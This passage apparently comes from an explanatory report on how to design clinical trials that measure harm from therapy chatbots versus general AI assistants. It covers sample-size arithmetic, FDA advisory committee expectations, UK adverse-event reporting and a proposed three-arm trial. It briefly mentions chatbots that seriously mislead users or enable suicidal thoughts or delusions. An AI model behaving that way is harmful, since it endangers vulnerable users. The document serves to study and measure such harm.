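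| 6.7% | 3.35% | 660 | 44 and 22 |
| 6.7% | 5% | 3,000 | 201 and 150 |
| 0.2% | 0.1% | 23,500 | 47 and 24 |

To detect a halving of harm, a trial needs about 40 to 50 cases in the group with more harm, however common the harm is. The number of cases matters more than the number of participants, so a trial of 400 people at high risk can reveal more about harm than a trial of 1,000 people who feel mostly fine. If specialized design prevented a quarter of deterioration instead of half, a trial would need many more participants, about 3,000 per group.

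The Nancy trial had about 125 people in each group. If 6.7% of Nancy's users deteriorated, about 18% of ChatGPT's users would have to deteriorate for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The ChatMind trial was even smaller. Neither was large enough to detect a difference of a plausible size, so the absence of a detected difference in harm is not evidence that the two kinds of chatbot are equally safe.

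To show that therapy chatbots and general AI assistants are about equally safe, researchers would have to rule out any difference large enough to matter. If the true deterioration rate were 6.7% for both, they would need about 2,450 people per group to rule out a rate two percentage points higher with either one.

These numbers also depend on the question researchers ask. Suppose a general assistant seriously misleads 2% of its users and a therapy chatbot misleads none. If researchers ask whether anything bad has happened, the rates might be 39% and 37%, because most of the troubles people report have nothing to do with either program. Detecting that difference would take about 9,200 people per group. If they ask specifically about harm from the chatbot's advice, the rates might be 2.5% and 0.5%, including a few mistaken reports in each group, and detecting the difference would take about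 575 people per group. The general question is still worth asking because it can reveal harms nobody thought of.

These figures assume that everyone answers the final survey. If 36% of people skipped it, as the paper's text reports for the ChatMind group, researchers would have to enroll about 1,030 people per group to end up with 660.

### What regulators want to see

In November 2025 the FDA asked its advisory committee to consider a hypothetical case in which a doctor prescribes a generative therapy chatbot to an adult with major depression who has repeatedly refused to see a therapist. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the committee wanted trials with stronger comparisons than a waitlist, few exclusion criteria and outcomes beyond the PHQ-9. It also wanted false-negative rates for safety events, meaning the share of real crises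 that the system misses.

The committee was more worried about a version that people could buy without a prescription. For that version, it wanted long-term safety data and high-quality trials by independent investigators "over a substantial duration of time", as the FDA put it in its summary the next day. Most trials so far have failed on at least one of these points, because they lasted a few weeks, excluded people at risk or had the maker's staff on the research team.

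The FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025) lists a safety monitoring plan among the things a trial needs. It describes the ideal control as a program that people use for as long as the treatment and that differs only in lacking the therapeutic element. A general assistant comes fairly close, since it offers conversation without a course of therapy. But unlike a dummy pill, it can give good or bad advice. If the two chatbots had the same harm rate, both could be safe or both could be dangerous. A trial would need a third group with no chatbot to find out which.

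The FDA has not authorized any generative AI device for a mental health condition. Michelle Tarver, who directs the agency's medical device center, told the committee that the agency had authorized more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, but none of this kind. *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?* (Moen, 2026), a page on the website of the app company Veisund, found none among the 1,614 devices on the FDA's list as of September 29, 2026.

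The FDA has cleared other software for psychiatric conditions. Kuntz (2026), in *FDA Grants Clearance to Motivista, the First Authorized Treatment for Negative Symptoms*, reports on Motivista, a prescription smartphone app for adults with schizophrenia to use alongside care from a clinician. Its maker, Click Therapeutics, had results from a phase 3 trial, the large kind that companies usually run before seeking approval. Motivista isn't conversational AI, so its clearance doesn't set a precedent for chatbots that write their own replies.

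The committee's chair, Ami Bhatt, said at the start of the November meeting that it would not focus on widely available AI tools, so general assistants were outside its scope. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI argued that wellness apps such as Ash could remain low-risk products under existing rules. Diana Zuckerman, president of the National Center for Health Research, replied in effect that the categories overlap, because a vulnerable user can go quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. Zuckerman's point is the stronger one for measuring harm, since a wellness label doesn't prevent people in crisis from using the app.

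In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in all kinds of medical devices, and it took comments until October 19. The FDA's introductory page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, says the paper is neither draft nor final guidance. One idea in the paper is to test a device's competence on benchmarks and then confirm the results in patients, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA issues discussion paper on GenAI medical devices*. For therapy chatbots, testing in patients would be essential, because nobody has shown that a good score in simulated crises predicts safety for real users.

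The law firm Crowell's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. There is a good case for this with rare harms. A trial would need 47,000 people to detect the halving of a harm that affects two in 1,000, so no company will detect it before launch. But reports from the public have no comparison group, and they depend on someone recognizing the harm and filling in a form. Michael Abrams of the advocacy group Public Citizen told the committee that the FDA too often approves products first and evaluates problems later, which he thought would be especially risky here.

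Britain has gone further in requiring such reports. New rules on monitoring medical devices after release took effect there in June 2025. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates these devices. Its *Report on Adverse Event (AE) reporting in digital mental health technologies (DMHTs)* (2025) explains that makers of software that counts as a medical device must report serious incidents. Its examples include a therapy chatbot that enables suicidal thoughts or delusions. The public can report problems through the agency's Yellow Card website.

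The duty to report applies to medical devices, and a general assistant may not count as one if its maker doesn't offer it as treatment. Therapy chatbots could therefore have an official record of harm while ChatGPT has none, even if ChatGPT were more dangerous. As in the ChatMind trial, the more closely monitored product would look worse.

The MHRA has also sponsored a standard for clinical studies of digital mental health products, with recommendations on control groups, participants, safety outcomes and length of follow-up. The draft, the British Standards Institution's *PAS 709:2026 Digital healthcare* (2026), is a code of practice that covers both trials before release and data from ordinary use. The standard is due to be published in early 2027, according to the MHRA's *Digital Mental Health Technology*. If researchers follow it, reviewers should at least be able to compare counts of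 harms across trials.

### A trial that could settle the matter

A decisive trial would randomly assign people to a therapy chatbot, a current general assistant or usual care without a chatbot. Participants should use the assistant as the public gets it, with all its safeguards on. The researchers would have to record which version people used and when it changed. Freezing both products for a year would be simpler, but by the end the trial would be testing outdated versions.

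The trial should include people with recent suicidal thoughts, because a bad reply could harm them most and because harm is more common among them, which makes a difference between the chatbots easier to detect. Each participant would need a safety plan and a clinician to call. Independent reviewers could monitor both chatbots' conversations under the same rules and step in when someone was in danger. Stepping in would prevent some of the harm the trial was meant to measure, so the researchers should record each time it happens as an outcome. They could start with a small group under close supervision and expand only if that went well, as the FDA's committee suggested. A separate committee would need the power to stop the trial early.

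Participants who know that a stranger may read their messages might not mention the things that most need testing. Monitoring would also require access to participants' conversations with the general assistant, which some would refuse to give.

The main outcome could be serious harm within a year, meaning a suicide attempt, an emergency psychiatric admission or a large, lasting rise in symptoms. Hospital records would cover many of the people who stopped answering questionnaires. Researchers could also send short monthly surveys asking people about advice they regretted, time with friends and postponed appointments. The Rosie trial ran for a year, so a chatbot study of that length is feasible, although Rosie's users were mostly well.

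Participants might not stick to their assigned chatbot. Anyone in the therapy group can open ChatGPT, and researchers can't ethically take away participants' phones. Suppose the therapy chatbot would halve a 6.7% rate of harm, but 30% of its users also talk to ChatGPT and face ChatGPT's full risk. The rate in the therapy group would be about 4.4% instead of 3.35%, and the number of participants needed in each group to detect the difference would rise from 660 to nearly 1,500.

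Neither Kuta and colleagues nor Zhu and colleagues ran anything like this. Both teams registered their trials, but the main outcomes they report are symptom or well-being scores.

Even the larger trial was too small to detect a difference in suicide deaths. At a suicide rate of 10 per 100,000 people a year, a trial would need about 470,000 people in each group for a year to detect a halving. Participants with recent suicidal thoughts would have a higher rate, but the trial would probably still need too many people to be practical. Researchers would have to compare suicide attempts and dangerous chatbot replies instead, and assume that these lead to death about equally often with both kinds of chatbot.
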